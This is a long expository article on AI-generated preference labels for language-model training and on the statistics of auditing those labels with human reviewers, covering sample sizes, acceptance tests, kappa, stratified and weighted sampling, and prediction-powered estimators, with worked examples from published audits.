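A policy may improve after training on AI labels even if the labels were not especially good. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) raised this possibility for the open models of the time in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Developers typically trained a model first on example answers from GPT-3.5, then on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage often raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points. But it was also the first stage to use GPT-4, so Sharma and colleagues asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the example answers instead.

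In tests of several base models on the same prompts, training only on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the two-stage method for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude supplied both. Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore seems to have come from using a weak model for the answers and a strong one for the labels.

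In a small simulation, a student whose answers ranked around the 40th percentile learned from 500,000 correctly labeled pairs of its own answers. Another student imitated 500,000 answers from a teacher around the 80th percentile and did better. Even perfect labels couldn't direct the first student toward excellent answers, because its pairs contained hardly any.

The model that produced the training labels, GPT-4 or Claude, also judged the final comparison, using the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that this should favor the policies trained on those labels, which makes the success of simple imitation more striking. But the judging may also have been biased toward imitation, because a model that imitates GPT-4's answers also picks up its style. Later research on preference leakage found that judges favored students trained on a related model's text much more than students trained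 on its labels. Without human judges, it is hard to tell which bias was larger.

Sharma and colleagues didn't compare AI labels with human labels, so their study doesn't show that AI labels are inaccurate or that human labels would have worked better. They limit their claim to replacing people with AI in the standard RLHF procedure, and warn against concluding that imitation is enough when people provide the data. People find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones, but a language model can need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, because it has to read both.

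The results also apply less directly to current systems. The experiments used DPO on a fixed set of pairs, whereas many developers now have a judge score new responses throughout training, which could let the policy produce better answers than its teacher's. Developers also commonly use strong models to write the example answers, so the mismatch that produced the large gains in 2023 is less likely now. To find out how much AI labels contribute to a current model, a developer would need to train another copy on example answers from the same labeler and have people compare the two policies.

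## How many labels people must review

Researchers have no generally accepted minimum for the number of AI labels that people should review. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, points out that they also have no widely adopted method for choosing the number and don't usually justify the one they pick. *LLM_annotate* (2026), a software package for annotating fictional characters, has a default of 100. *IncompeBench* (2026), a benchmark for music search, used 385. Among the 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), the number of experts who checked the AI judges ranged from none, in 13 studies, to 262 physicians.

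How many labels people review should depend on the claim the developer wants to make. Reviewing 246 labels is enough to estimate an agreement rate of about 80 percent to within 5 points. It isn't enough to show reliably that the rate exceeds 75 percent, and it could easily miss an error that affects one label in 500.

These calculations assume that the developer picks the labels for people to review (the audit sample) completely at random from the batch and checks the result only once, when the review is finished. Checking repeatedly, or sampling some labels more heavily than others, requires different formulas. The calculations also count every difference between the AI label and the human reference label as a disagreement, even if the person was wrong.

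### Estimating an agreement rate

Suppose people review n labels, and the developer scores each one 1 if it matches the human reference label and 0 if it doesn't. *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, treats defective products the same way and states that the number of defectives in a random sample from a large lot follows a binomial distribution. If the agreement rate in the whole batch is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of the average's variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's agreement rate and the batch's.

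In about 95 percent of samples, the two rates are within z = 1.96 standard errors of each other. A developer who wants a margin of d therefore needs

d = z √(p(1 − p)/n), or n = z²p(1 − p)/d²

With an expected agreement rate of 80 percent and a margin of 5 points, n is 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 245.9, so people must review 246 labels. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels. A margin of 3 points requires 683 labels, and a margin of 1 point requires 6,147.

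The formula requires a guess at p, the quantity the developer wants to measure. An earlier batch may provide one. Otherwise, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample size, 385 labels for a margin of 5 points. *IncompeBench* cites the standard formula for a proportion, and its 385 pairs match a guess of 0.5. At a dollar per human label, reviewing 385 labels instead of 246 costs only $139 more.

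The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which can fail in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many evaluations with known true scores. With 100 items, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time. The problem is most obvious when agreement is near 100 percent. If all 20 reviewed labels match, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives an agreement rate of 100 percent with no uncertainty.

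Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true rate for which the observed result would be unsurprising, using a standard error calculated separately for each rate. For 20 matches out of 20, it runs from 84 to 100 percent. *LLM_annotate* uses a Bayesian interval. When a researcher judged 95 of 100 annotations completely correct, the software reported a range of 89 to 98 percent. An exact binomial interval is another option, but it tends to be wider than necessary.

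### Reviewing a fixed percentage of the batch

Some audits check a fixed percentage of the batch. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, had people rate 5 percent of one model's outputs, or 198 items. That was a reasonable number, but 5 percent would not suit every batch. It would be only 20 labels in a batch of 400, and 10,000 in the hypothetical batch of 200,000.

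Reviewing 1 percent of each batch has the same problem. For a batch of 2,000, people would review 20 labels, and an agreement rate of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 18 points, which makes the estimate almost useless. For the batch of 200,000, they would review 2,000 labels and get a margin of about 2 points, which is more precise than most decisions need. The formula for n doesn't include batch size because a random label from a large batch is just as informative as one from a very large batch.

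Batch size does matter when people review a substantial part of the batch, since there is then less left to be uncertain about. If the batch contains N labels, the required number falls to

n / (1 + (n − 1)/N)

For a margin of 5 points, this reduces the number of labels to review from 246 to 220 in a batch of 2,000 and to 166 in a batch of 500. It makes no difference in a batch of 200,000. The reduction is valid only for claims about the batch itself. A developer who wants to know how the labeler will do on similar prompts next month needs the full 246, because the current batch is then itself a sample.

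### Showing that agreement exceeds a threshold

Suppose the developer will use the labels only if agreement exceeds 75 percent. Reviewing only 246 labels would then fail many good labelers. The margin is 5 points, so the estimate must be at least 80 percent to pass, and a labeler whose true rate is 80 percent will get a lower estimate in about half of all samples.

An acceptance test sets limits on two mistakes. Here, a labeler whose true agreement rate is 75 percent should have only a 5 percent chance of passing, and one whose true rate is 80 percent should have an 80 percent chance. The second figure is the test's power. The pass mark must then be 1.645 standard errors above 75 percent and 0.84 standard errors below 80 percent. Both conditions hold when

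n = [(1.645 √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 √(0.80 × 0.20)) / (0.80 − 0.75)]² ≈ 440

The pass mark is about 78.4 percent, or 345 matches out of 440. With 246 labels, a labeler with a true rate of 80 percent would pass only 57 percent of the time. NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives the sample size for a two-sided test, which also detects rates below the threshold. With the same numbers, that test requires about 560 labels.

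The number of labels people must review rises steeply as the true agreement rate approaches the threshold. The invented batch has an agreement rate of 78 percent. With the same limits on both mistakes, people would have to review about 1,250 labels to show that this rate exceeds 75 percent. A developer who can't get that many labels reviewed may have to accept a lower threshold or a greater chance of rejecting a good labeler.

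Testing a more lenient claim can take far fewer items. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator, and suggests using 50 to 100 items and at least three annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares both that person's labels and the model's with those of the remaining annotators. On each item, whichever matches the remaining annotators better gets a point, and both get one if they tie. The model passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of the annotators.

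The comparison includes an allowance in the model's favor because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for expert annotators, so the model can win even if its score is almost 20 points below the person's. At 0.2, the best model usually passed with fewer than 100 items. At 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150, and it failed on three of the ten datasets regardless of the number of items. A pass supports using the model in place of one more annotator, but it doesn't establish that the model's agreement rate exceeds 75 percent or any other threshold. Several people must also label each item, so 100 items and three annotators require 300 human labels.

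### Ruling out a rare, severe error

If one response in a safety pair clearly breaks a safety rule and the other doesn't, an inverted label marks the harmful response as better. A mistake in the code that reads the labeler's answers could cause this. A developer wants evidence that such labels are very rare, and knowing the overall agreement rate to within 5 points doesn't provide it.

If a share q of the labels are inverted, a random sample of n contains none of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of q with 95 percent confidence, the developer needs a sample large enough that this probability is at most 5 percent:

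n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* works through this calculation for a defect rate of 1 percent and gets 298.07, so people must review 299 items and find no defects to rule out that rate. Ruling out a rate of 2 percent takes 149 clean labels, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes 2,995. Reviewing 100 labels is not enough to rule out a 1 percent error rate, because 37 percent of samples that size would contain no errors at that rate.

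There is also a shortcut, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three. If reviewers find no errors in n labels, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n, so 300 labels without an error put the rate below about 1 percent. The shortcut works only for 95 percent confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* favors a formula that allows other levels. A developer might want a higher level for an especially dangerous error. At 99 percent confidence, ruling out an error rate of 1 percent takes 459 labels without an error.

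Finding no errors doesn't mean there are none. If 10,000 of the pairs in the invented batch are safety pairs, an error rate just under 1 percent could still leave almost 100 inverted labels. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thorough the search for harmful events was. If reviewers notice only 80 percent of inverted labels, a true rate of 1 percent looks like 0.8 percent, and reviewers must find no errors in 373 labels, instead of 299, to rule out the 1 percent rate.

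A zero-error plan can also reject good labelers. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit, a sample of 299 still has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one inverted label. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the more general method that manufacturers use. Each plan sets a sample size and an acceptance number, which is the most defects the sample may contain. The plan should protect the customer from bad lots and the supplier from having good ones rejected. For a limit of 1 percent, allowing one inverted label raises the sample from 299 to 473, but it also raises the chance that a labeler with a true rate of 0.1 percent passes from 74 to 92 percent. The developer must choose the acceptance number before the review, since raising it after finding an error would defeat its purpose.

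Zero-error plans suit inverted safety labels because these should be rare, reviewers can usually recognize them, and even a few can matter. Disagreements over ordinary preferences meet none of these conditions. A labeler that agrees with people 80 percent of the time has only an 11 percent chance of matching them on ten labels in a row, so it would almost certainly fail a plan that required 299 matches. Many of its disagreements would also be close calls. If the labeler prefers one good answer about a wool jumper and the reviewer prefers another, the developer learns little about whether the batch is fit to use.

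### Separate claims about parts of the batch

An overall agreement rate can hide a subgroup in which the labeler does badly. A stratum is a subgroup, such as safety prompts or coding questions, that the developer samples and reports on separately. With an expected agreement rate of 80 percent and a margin of error of 5 points, people must review 246 labels per stratum, or 1,476 labels for six strata.

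Dividing a sample of 246 labels equally among the six strata would leave 41 in each, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points per stratum. A simple random sample could include even fewer labels from a small stratum. If safety prompts made up 2 percent of the batch, only about five of the 246 labels would come from them.

Published audits often acknowledge that they have too few human-checked labels for reliable estimates within subgroups. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) checked an AI judge against a person on 200 responses, but most safety categories had too few examples for reliable estimates. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI assistants go beyond what the user asked for, had only about four human-checked items for each combination of model and situation. With four items, the agreement rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or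 100 percent.

With 1,476 labels, each of the six intervals has a 95 percent chance of containing the true rate for its stratum, but the chance that all six do is 0.95⁶, or 74 percent. If the developer plans to act on whichever stratum looks worst, it makes sense to use wider intervals or a larger sample. Keeping a margin of 5 points while limiting the chance that any interval excludes the true rate to about 5 percent takes 446 labels per stratum, or 2,676 in total.

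### Several pairs from the same prompt

Reviewers can save time by judging several pairs of responses to one prompt, because they only have to read the prompt once. But if a prompt is ambiguous or outside the labeler's knowledge, the labeler may get all of its pairs wrong. Four pairs from one prompt therefore contain less information than four from different prompts. The usual correction is the design effect,

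1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between matches on two pairs from the same prompt. With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, and the 246 labels become about 394.

The right value of ρ can be very different from 0.2. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it for scores on benchmarks whose problems share a source. The correlation was 0.74 for school mathematics problems generated from the same template and about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software repository. With four pairs per prompt, the number of labels to review would rise from 246 to 276 if preference labels were as correlated as the coding tasks, and to 792 if they were as correlated as the mathematics problems. These correlations are for whether a model solves a problem, so a developer still needs to estimate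 ρ for whether AI and human labels match.

Qiu's mathematics results also show that the number of items can be misleading. A score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. An analyst who treated the problems as independent would have calculated about the same margin of error in both cases.

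Correcting for this using only the audited items is difficult if they come from few sources. Qiu tried resampling whole templates, a standard method, but with ten templates the resulting 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 85 percent of the time. With coding tasks from a single repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because one repository gives no information about how repositories differ. When Qiu widened the intervals using a correlation from separate pilot data, they contained the true score 93 to 98 percent of the time for the mathematics problems. A developer can similarly estimate ρ from an earlier audit of the same labeler.

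The simplest solution is to review one pair per prompt. If the 200,000 pairs came from 50,000 prompts with four pairs each, a simple random sample of 246 pairs would contain, on average, less than one case of two pairs sharing a prompt, so the correction matters mainly when the developer samples prompts and reviews all their pairs.

### High agreement with low kappa

Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is important when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose people review 1,000 labels that record whether a response breaks a safety rule, and find 50 violations. A labeler that never reports a violation agrees with them 95 percent of the time, but its kappa is zero because it would agree just as often without reading the responses.

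A second labeler reports 20 violations, of which 10 are real. It also agrees with people on 950 labels: the 10 violations it found and 940 of the acceptable responses. The chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.2 percent, so

kappa = (0.950 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932) = 0.26

This labeler missed 40 of the 50 violations. If half of the responses had been violations and the labeler had flagged half of all responses, the same 95 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

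*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found much the same thing in practice. AI models checked BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. The models agreed with the majority vote of a group of people on 93.7 to 95.3 percent of pairs, while a separate panel of five people agreed with it on 93.4 percent. But only 5.5 percent of the pairs were faulty, so a model that approved every pair would have scored about 94.5 percent. The AI models found 9 to 20 percent of the faulty pairs, while a person working alone found 47 percent.

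For a rare violation, the developer should report both kappa and the share of real violations that the labeler catches. The sample size for that share is the number of violations people find, not the number of labels they review. In the example, people reviewed 1,000 labels but found only 50 violations. The labeler caught 20 percent of those, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

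Kappa has a wider margin of error than the agreement rate it is calculated from. When chance agreement is 50 percent, as in preference pairs shown in random order, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so its margin is twice as wide. With 246 labels and 80 percent agreement, kappa is 0.60 with a margin of 0.10. Reducing that margin to 0.05 takes four times as many labels, or 984.

### Two published audits

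In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether small, cheap models could replace large ones in marking responses against a rubric. They used GPT-4o's marks as the reference and checked some of them by having one person mark 100 responses on six criteria each, without seeing GPT-4o's marks. The responses formed 50 pairs, and the person's marks and GPT-4o's favored the same response in 48 of them (96 percent).

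For 48 agreements out of 50, the exact 95 percent confidence interval is about 86 to 99.5 percent. (The normal approximation gives an upper limit above 100 percent.) The audit is therefore good evidence that agreement on pairs like these is above 85 percent, but it can't establish that agreement is above 90 percent. A larger audit would have been practical, since at 96 percent agreement a margin of error of 3 points takes only 164 pairs.

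The pairs were also easier than average. Xie and colleagues excluded pairs in which GPT-4o had given both responses the same score. Each prompt had four responses, including a deliberately bad one that scored 0.89 out of 10 on average. If they otherwise chose pairs at random, at least half included the bad response. A larger sample chosen the same way would have narrowed the interval, but the agreement rate would still have been too high for ordinary pairs.

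Each response contributed six of the 600 marks. If marks on the same response had a correlation of 0.2, the 600 would carry about as much information as 300 independent marks. The weighted agreement rate was 90.9 percent. The unweighted rate was probably lower, because agreement was higher on mandatory requirements, which count three times as much as qualities such as clarity. All 600 marks also depend on one person's reading of the rubric, and more marks from the same person wouldn't change that.

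The audit compared GPT-4o's labels with a person's but did not check the small judges. On the same benchmark, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters matched GPT-4o on 87.5 percent of weighted marks. If that rate and GPT-4o's rate of agreement with the person held for the same marks, the small judge could match the person on anywhere from 78.4 to 96.6 percent, depending on how far its errors overlapped with GPT-4o's. Xie and colleagues describe GPT-4o's labels as a working reference rather than human ground truth. A modest audit is defensible for that purpose, but it doesn't support a claim that the small judge agrees with people 96 percent of the time.

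Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) did a much larger audit in *SciIntBench*, which tests whether language models refuse to help with scientific misconduct. They used GPT-5.5 as the main judge of 21,600 responses. Three people independently labeled a sample of 1,000, of which 997 were usable. The sample included 200 responses for each of five framings of the request. Four framings sought help with misconduct, ranging from overt to covert, and the fifth was benign.

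GPT-5.5 matched the majority of the three people on 90.8 percent of the responses, with a kappa of 0.857. The margin of error is 1.8 percentage points if the responses are independent. Some may be correlated, because the benchmark has only 270 scenarios and the sample averaged almost four responses per scenario. A correlation of 0.2 between responses to the same scenario would raise the margin to about 2.2 points, still far smaller than the margin for an estimate from 50 pairs.

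The sample was also large enough to find a weakness that isn't visible in the overall rate. On requests with the second most covert framing, GPT-5.5 matched the majority only 77.7 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.545 and a 95 percent interval for the agreement rate of roughly 71 to 83 percent. People also found those responses difficult, and all chose the same label only 77.2 percent of the time. On requests with the most covert framing, GPT-5.5's agreement was 96.5 percent, so the difficulty didn't steadily increase as the misconduct became less obvious. An audit of 50 responses would have included about ten from each framing, far too few to find this pattern.

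Meguimtsop and colleagues also compared GPT-5.5 with a second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7. The two agreed on 96.3 percent of all responses, with a kappa of 0.942. On the benign requests, they had the highest agreement of any framing, at 99.0 percent, but the lowest kappa, at 0.820. Those two figures imply that the judges would have agreed about 94 percent of the time by chance, presumably because models helped with nearly all of the benign requests.

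This precision required almost 3,000 human judgments, compared with 600 marks by one person in the other audit. Much of the extra work came from using three annotators, which gives a more reliable reference label and shows how often people disagree. It does less to narrow the margin of error, which depends mainly on how many different responses people review.

### From claim to sample size

The numbers below are for 95 percent confidence and an expected agreement rate of 80 percent, unless the table gives another figure. The acceptance tests have a 5 percent chance of passing a labeler whose true agreement rate equals the threshold and an 80 percent chance of passing one with the stated true rate.

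| Claim | Labels people must review |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate to within 5 points | 246 |
| Agreement rate to within 5 points, with no prior estimate | 385 |
| Agreement rate to within 3 points | 683 |
| Agreement rate to within 5 points, four pairs per prompt, correlation 0.2 | about 394 |
| Agreement rate to within 5 points in each of six strata | 1,476 |
| Kappa to within 0.05, evenly divided labels | 984 |
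| Agreement exceeds 75%, when it is really 80% | about 440 |
| Agreement exceeds 75%, when it is really 78% | about 1,250 |
| Severe errors affect less than 2% of labels | 149, with none found |
| Severe errors affect less than 1% of labels | 299 with none found, or 473 with at most one |

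## Choosing which labels people review

The sample sizes so far assume that the developer picks labels for review completely at random. Random selection can seem wasteful because some AI labels are much more likely to be wrong than others, and the labeler's output often gives a clue about which ones. For example, a label with a probability of 0.55 looks more doubtful than one with 0.99. A developer with a budget for 1,000 human reviews may want to use them all on doubtful labels.

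Which labels people should review depends on what the review is for. To measure the quality of the whole batch, the developer needs a representative sample, including labels nobody has reason to doubt. If the aim is to find and fix bad labels, it is better to look where they are common. Both are worth doing, but the results of a search for errors shouldn't be used to estimate the quality of the whole batch.

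### What happens when people review only doubtful labels

Suppose that the labeler had low confidence in 50,000 labels of the invented batch and high confidence in the other 150,000. The batch might then look like this:

| | Low confidence | High confidence | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 50,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| Agreement rate | 60% | 84% | 78% |
| Disagreements with people | 20,000 | 24,000 | 44,000 |
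| Disagreements expected in 1,000 reviews | 400 | 160 | 220 |

Reviewing low-confidence labels finds 400 disagreements in 1,000 reviews, compared with 220 for a random sample. However, it underestimates the overall agreement rate, giving about 60 percent when the true rate is 78, and reviewing more low-confidence labels only brings the estimate closer to 60.

It also misses more than half of the disagreements, because 24,000 of the 44,000 are among the high-confidence labels. Those 24,000 may be the more harmful ones, because when labels are probabilities, a wrong label of 0.99 trains the reward model toward a much wider score gap than a wrong label of 0.55. A labeler that strongly favors long responses will also be confidently wrong about many short ones.

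Even if people reviewed all 50,000 low-confidence labels, the other 150,000 could all be right or all be wrong, so the labeler's overall agreement rate could be anywhere from 15 to 90 percent. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives limits of this kind for any partly reviewed set of AI outputs. Without further assumptions, a developer can narrow the range only by randomly sampling the unreviewed labels.

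### A random core with targeted reviews

A better plan combines a random sample of the whole batch with extra reviews of suspicious labels. Each label then has an audit probability, which is the known chance that a person will review it. If the developer sets this at 0.2 percent for high-confidence labels and 1.4 percent for low-confidence ones, people will review an average of 300 high-confidence labels and 700 low-confidence ones.

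If the results match the table, people agree with 252 of the 300 and 420 of the 700. That is 67.2 percent of the reviewed labels, which is too low for the batch because low-confidence labels are overrepresented. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the label's audit probability:

agreement rate = (1/N) Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here N is the number of labels in the batch, the sum runs over the reviewed labels, yᵢ is 1 if the AI label matches the human one and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is the audit probability. Each reviewed high-confidence label stands for 500 labels in the batch, and each low-confidence one for about 71. The 252 high-confidence matches therefore count as 126,000 and the 420 low-confidence matches as 30,000, for a total of 156,000 out of 200,000, or 78 percent.

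The weighting works because a label with an audit probability of 0.2 percent enters one audit in 500 and then counts 500 times. Averaged over all possible audits, it counts exactly once. The weighting can't correct for labels with an audit probability of zero, because they are never reviewed.

Targeting makes the measurement less precise. The estimate above has a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points, while reviewing 1,000 labels chosen completely at random would give 2.6. The 1,000 reviews give about the same precision as 630 random ones, but reviewers find 328 disagreements instead of 220.

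Very small audit probabilities can also make the estimate unreliable. If people review a label that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of review, it stands for 10,000 labels, and that single result moves the estimate for the batch by 5 points. The developer should therefore set a minimum probability, such as the 0.2 percent in the example.

The weights depend on accurate records, so the developer should compute each label's audit probability before the draw, store it with the label, and use a random number generator to select labels. If a label can enter the audit by two independent routes, with probabilities c and t, its audit probability is 1 − (1 − c)(1 − t). A label that the developer always reviews, perhaps because the prompt mentions self-harm, has an audit probability of 1 and therefore a weight of 1. If each label is drawn independently, the number of reviews varies by chance, so it is usually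 better to divide by the sum of the weights than by N, or to draw a fixed number of labels from each group.

Some labels come up for review with no known probability, such as when a user complains about a response or an engineer notices an odd label while looking for something else. People should correct these labels, but the developer should leave them out of the estimate unless the random draw also selected them. For rare, severe errors, the 299 clean labels that rule out an error rate of 1 percent must likewise come from a random sample of the safety pairs. Targeted reviews are a good way to find inverted labels, but finding none in a hand-picked set doesn't show how rare they are.

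### Dividing the reviews among groups

If measurement were the only purpose, the developer could choose the number of reviews per stratum to make the margin of error as small as possible. The solution, known as Neyman allocation, gives stratum j a share of the reviews proportional to

Nⱼ √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

where Nⱼ is the number of labels in the stratum and pⱼ is its agreement rate. Large strata get more reviews, and so do strata with agreement near 50 percent, where each result is hardest to predict.

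For the two confidence groups, the formula sends 692 of 1,000 reviews to high-confidence labels and 308 to low-confidence ones. A low-confidence label is then only about a third more likely to be reviewed than a high-confidence one, whereas under the targeted plan it was seven times as likely. The margin of error is 2.46 points, compared with 2.49 if the reviews are divided in proportion to the size of the groups, 750 and 250. The developer can therefore use the proportional split, which doesn't require knowing the agreement rates in advance, and lose very little precision.

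Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in real model outputs. Language models answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. The researchers grouped the answers into bands by confidence, then simulated thousands of audits that checked only some answers against the answer key. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54 percent of the questions correctly. With 200 checked answers, the typical error of the accuracy estimate was 2.46 percentage points under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation using the true rates. When every band received the same number of checks, the error was 4.56 points.

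A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Proportional allocation was therefore as accurate as about 250 random checks, and equal allocation only as accurate as about 75. Most answers fell into one or two confidence bands, so equal allocation put most of its checks in bands that hardly affected the overall rate. Equal allocation still makes sense when the developer wants a separate estimate for each stratum, but the overall rate must then weight each stratum by its size.

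Stratified estimates do not require accurate confidence ratings, because confidence only sorts the answers into groups, and random checks then measure the accuracy of each group. On a second benchmark, MMMU-Pro, which includes images, all eight models overestimated their accuracy, by as much as 59.6 points, but the stratified estimates stayed close to the truth. Poor ratings make the groups more alike, which removes the benefit of sorting but does not bias the result.

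If agreement rates probably differ a lot between strata, a developer can estimate them with a pilot. Choi and colleagues reviewed ten outputs per stratum and divided the remaining reviews according to the results. Ten matches out of ten would make a stratum appear to have no errors and need no further reviews, so they added half a match and half a mismatch to each stratum's pilot results. The final estimate must count the pilot results as observed and use only the later sample to estimate agreement in the rest of the stratum. Pooling the two samples could bias the estimate because the pilot results determined how many outputs people reviewed later.

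More elaborate methods give each label its own audit probability. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) sets this probability in proportion to a predictive model's uncertainty, then weights the audited labels to correct for their unequal chances of selection. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) restates the theoretical result that the best audit probability for estimating an average is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error on that item. That size is hard to know beforehand. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that poor uncertainty scores make the estimates noisy and the intervals wide, so it moves the audit probabilities partway back toward equal ones.

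A labeler's doubts can be a poor guide to which labels people should review. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, compared several ways of choosing items in a simulation with three AI judges. Choosing items on which the judges were uncertain did about as well as choosing at random, and choosing those on which they disagreed did markedly worse. A rule that used earlier human labels to learn where human labels were hard to predict needed 10.4 percent fewer of them than random choice. The simulated judges were simple formulas, so the exact figures may not carry over to real ones, but the modest gain matches the other evidence. A developer who wants a good measurement loses little by sampling at random or in proportion to the size of each stratum.

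### Using AI judgments to reduce the number of human labels

So far, the AI's output has only helped decide which labels people review, but it can also be used to calculate estimates from their reviews. Suppose a developer checks the labeler for length bias by estimating how often people would choose the longer response across the whole batch. The labeler chose it in 63 percent of all 200,000 pairs. People review a random 500 of those pairs and choose the longer response in 57 percent, while the labeler chose it in 64 percent of the same 500.

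The labeler was 7 points too high in the sample. Prediction-powered inference assumes that it is about 7 points too high everywhere and subtracts the difference, giving 63 − 7 = 56 percent. In the form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives for yes-or-no labels, the estimate is

AI average over the whole batch − average of (AI label − human label) in the reviewed sample

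The estimate is right on average however biased the labeler is, provided that people review a random sample. Its precision depends on how much the difference between the two labels varies. With a very large batch, the variance is approximately

(share of disagreements − squared bias) / number of human labels

If the labeler and people disagree on 22 percent of pairs, this is (0.22 − 0.07²)/500, and the margin of error is 4.1 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 4.3 points, so the AI labels hardly help.

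AI labels can even make the estimate worse. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge 39,716 pairs of chatbot responses that people had already compared, and the model agreed with them on 68.34 percent. The variance of a single human choice can't exceed 0.25, but with disagreement on 31.66 percent of pairs, the variance of the difference between the AI and human labels is larger than that unless the bias is above 25 points. For an overall win rate, a developer would do better to ignore GPT-5.2's labels than to correct them in this way. The paper instead trains a classifier to predict where the AI and people will agree, and uses the AI labels selectively.

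A simpler remedy is to give the AI labels less weight:

human average in the sample + λ × (AI average over the whole batch − AI average in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the AI labels. The best weight in the example is about 0.57, which gives 57 − 0.57 = 56.4 percent with a margin of 3.6 points. Without the AI labels, it would take about 715 human labels, rather than 500, to reach that margin. With large samples, a well-chosen weight does no worse than human labels alone, although choosing it from only a few labels adds uncertainty.

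The doubly robust estimator extends the idea to audits in which labels have different audit probabilities:

(1/N) Σ [ mᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ)(yᵢ − mᵢ) ]

The sum now covers every label in the batch. Here mᵢ is the predicted human result, and Rᵢ is 1 if people reviewed the label and 0 if they didn't. Every label contributes its prediction, and a reviewed label also contributes a weighted correction for the prediction's error. If every prediction is zero, the method reduces to inverse-probability weighting. If all audit probabilities are equal and the predictions are the AI labels, it becomes prediction-powered inference.

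Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. In ordinary missing-data problems, such as a survey that some people ignore, researchers have to guess the probability of a response. Here the developer knows the audit probabilities because it set them, so bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

### Kim's formula for the number of reviews

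Kim uses the doubly robust estimator to work out how many human ratings a study needs when AI ratings are available. The starting point is n*, the number of human ratings that would be enough without any AI. If N items have AI ratings and people rate a random share π of them, the combined estimate is as precise as n* human ratings when

σ²/n* = (1/N) [ σ² + ((1 − π)/π) σ²(1 − R²) ]

where σ² is the variance of the human ratings and R² is the share of that variance that the AI ratings explain. The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people rated all N items. The second is the penalty for having them rate only some, and it shrinks as the AI ratings become better predictors. With n = πN for the number of human ratings, rearranging gives

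n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R² n*/N)

Kim's example has a target of 200 human ratings and an R² of 0.70. If 2,000 items have AI ratings, people need to rate only 65. Adding more AI ratings could save at most five more human ratings, because n can never fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

When the AI predicts some types of item better than others, people should rate more items of the types it predicts badly. In another of Kim's examples, the AI's predictions have an R² of 0.8 for one group of 500 items and 0.3 for another. The best division needs 94 human ratings, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Rating 150 items from the first group and 45 from the second gives the same precision but takes 195 ratings. Rating the same share of each group would take only about 101, so here too the best division is slightly better than the simple one.

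The formula depends on an R² from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates how well the AI predicts, people will rate too few items and the estimate will be less precise than planned. Kim suggests using a cautiously low R² or trying a range of values. The method also treats human ratings as correct, so it doesn't account for careless or inconsistent reviewers.

### Predicting whether a label is right

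An audit of AI labels measures whether a person agrees with each label. Every label implies the same prediction, that the person will agree, so this prediction explains none of the variation in agreement. The R² between AI and human *preferences*, however high, is therefore the wrong number to use in Kim's formula here.

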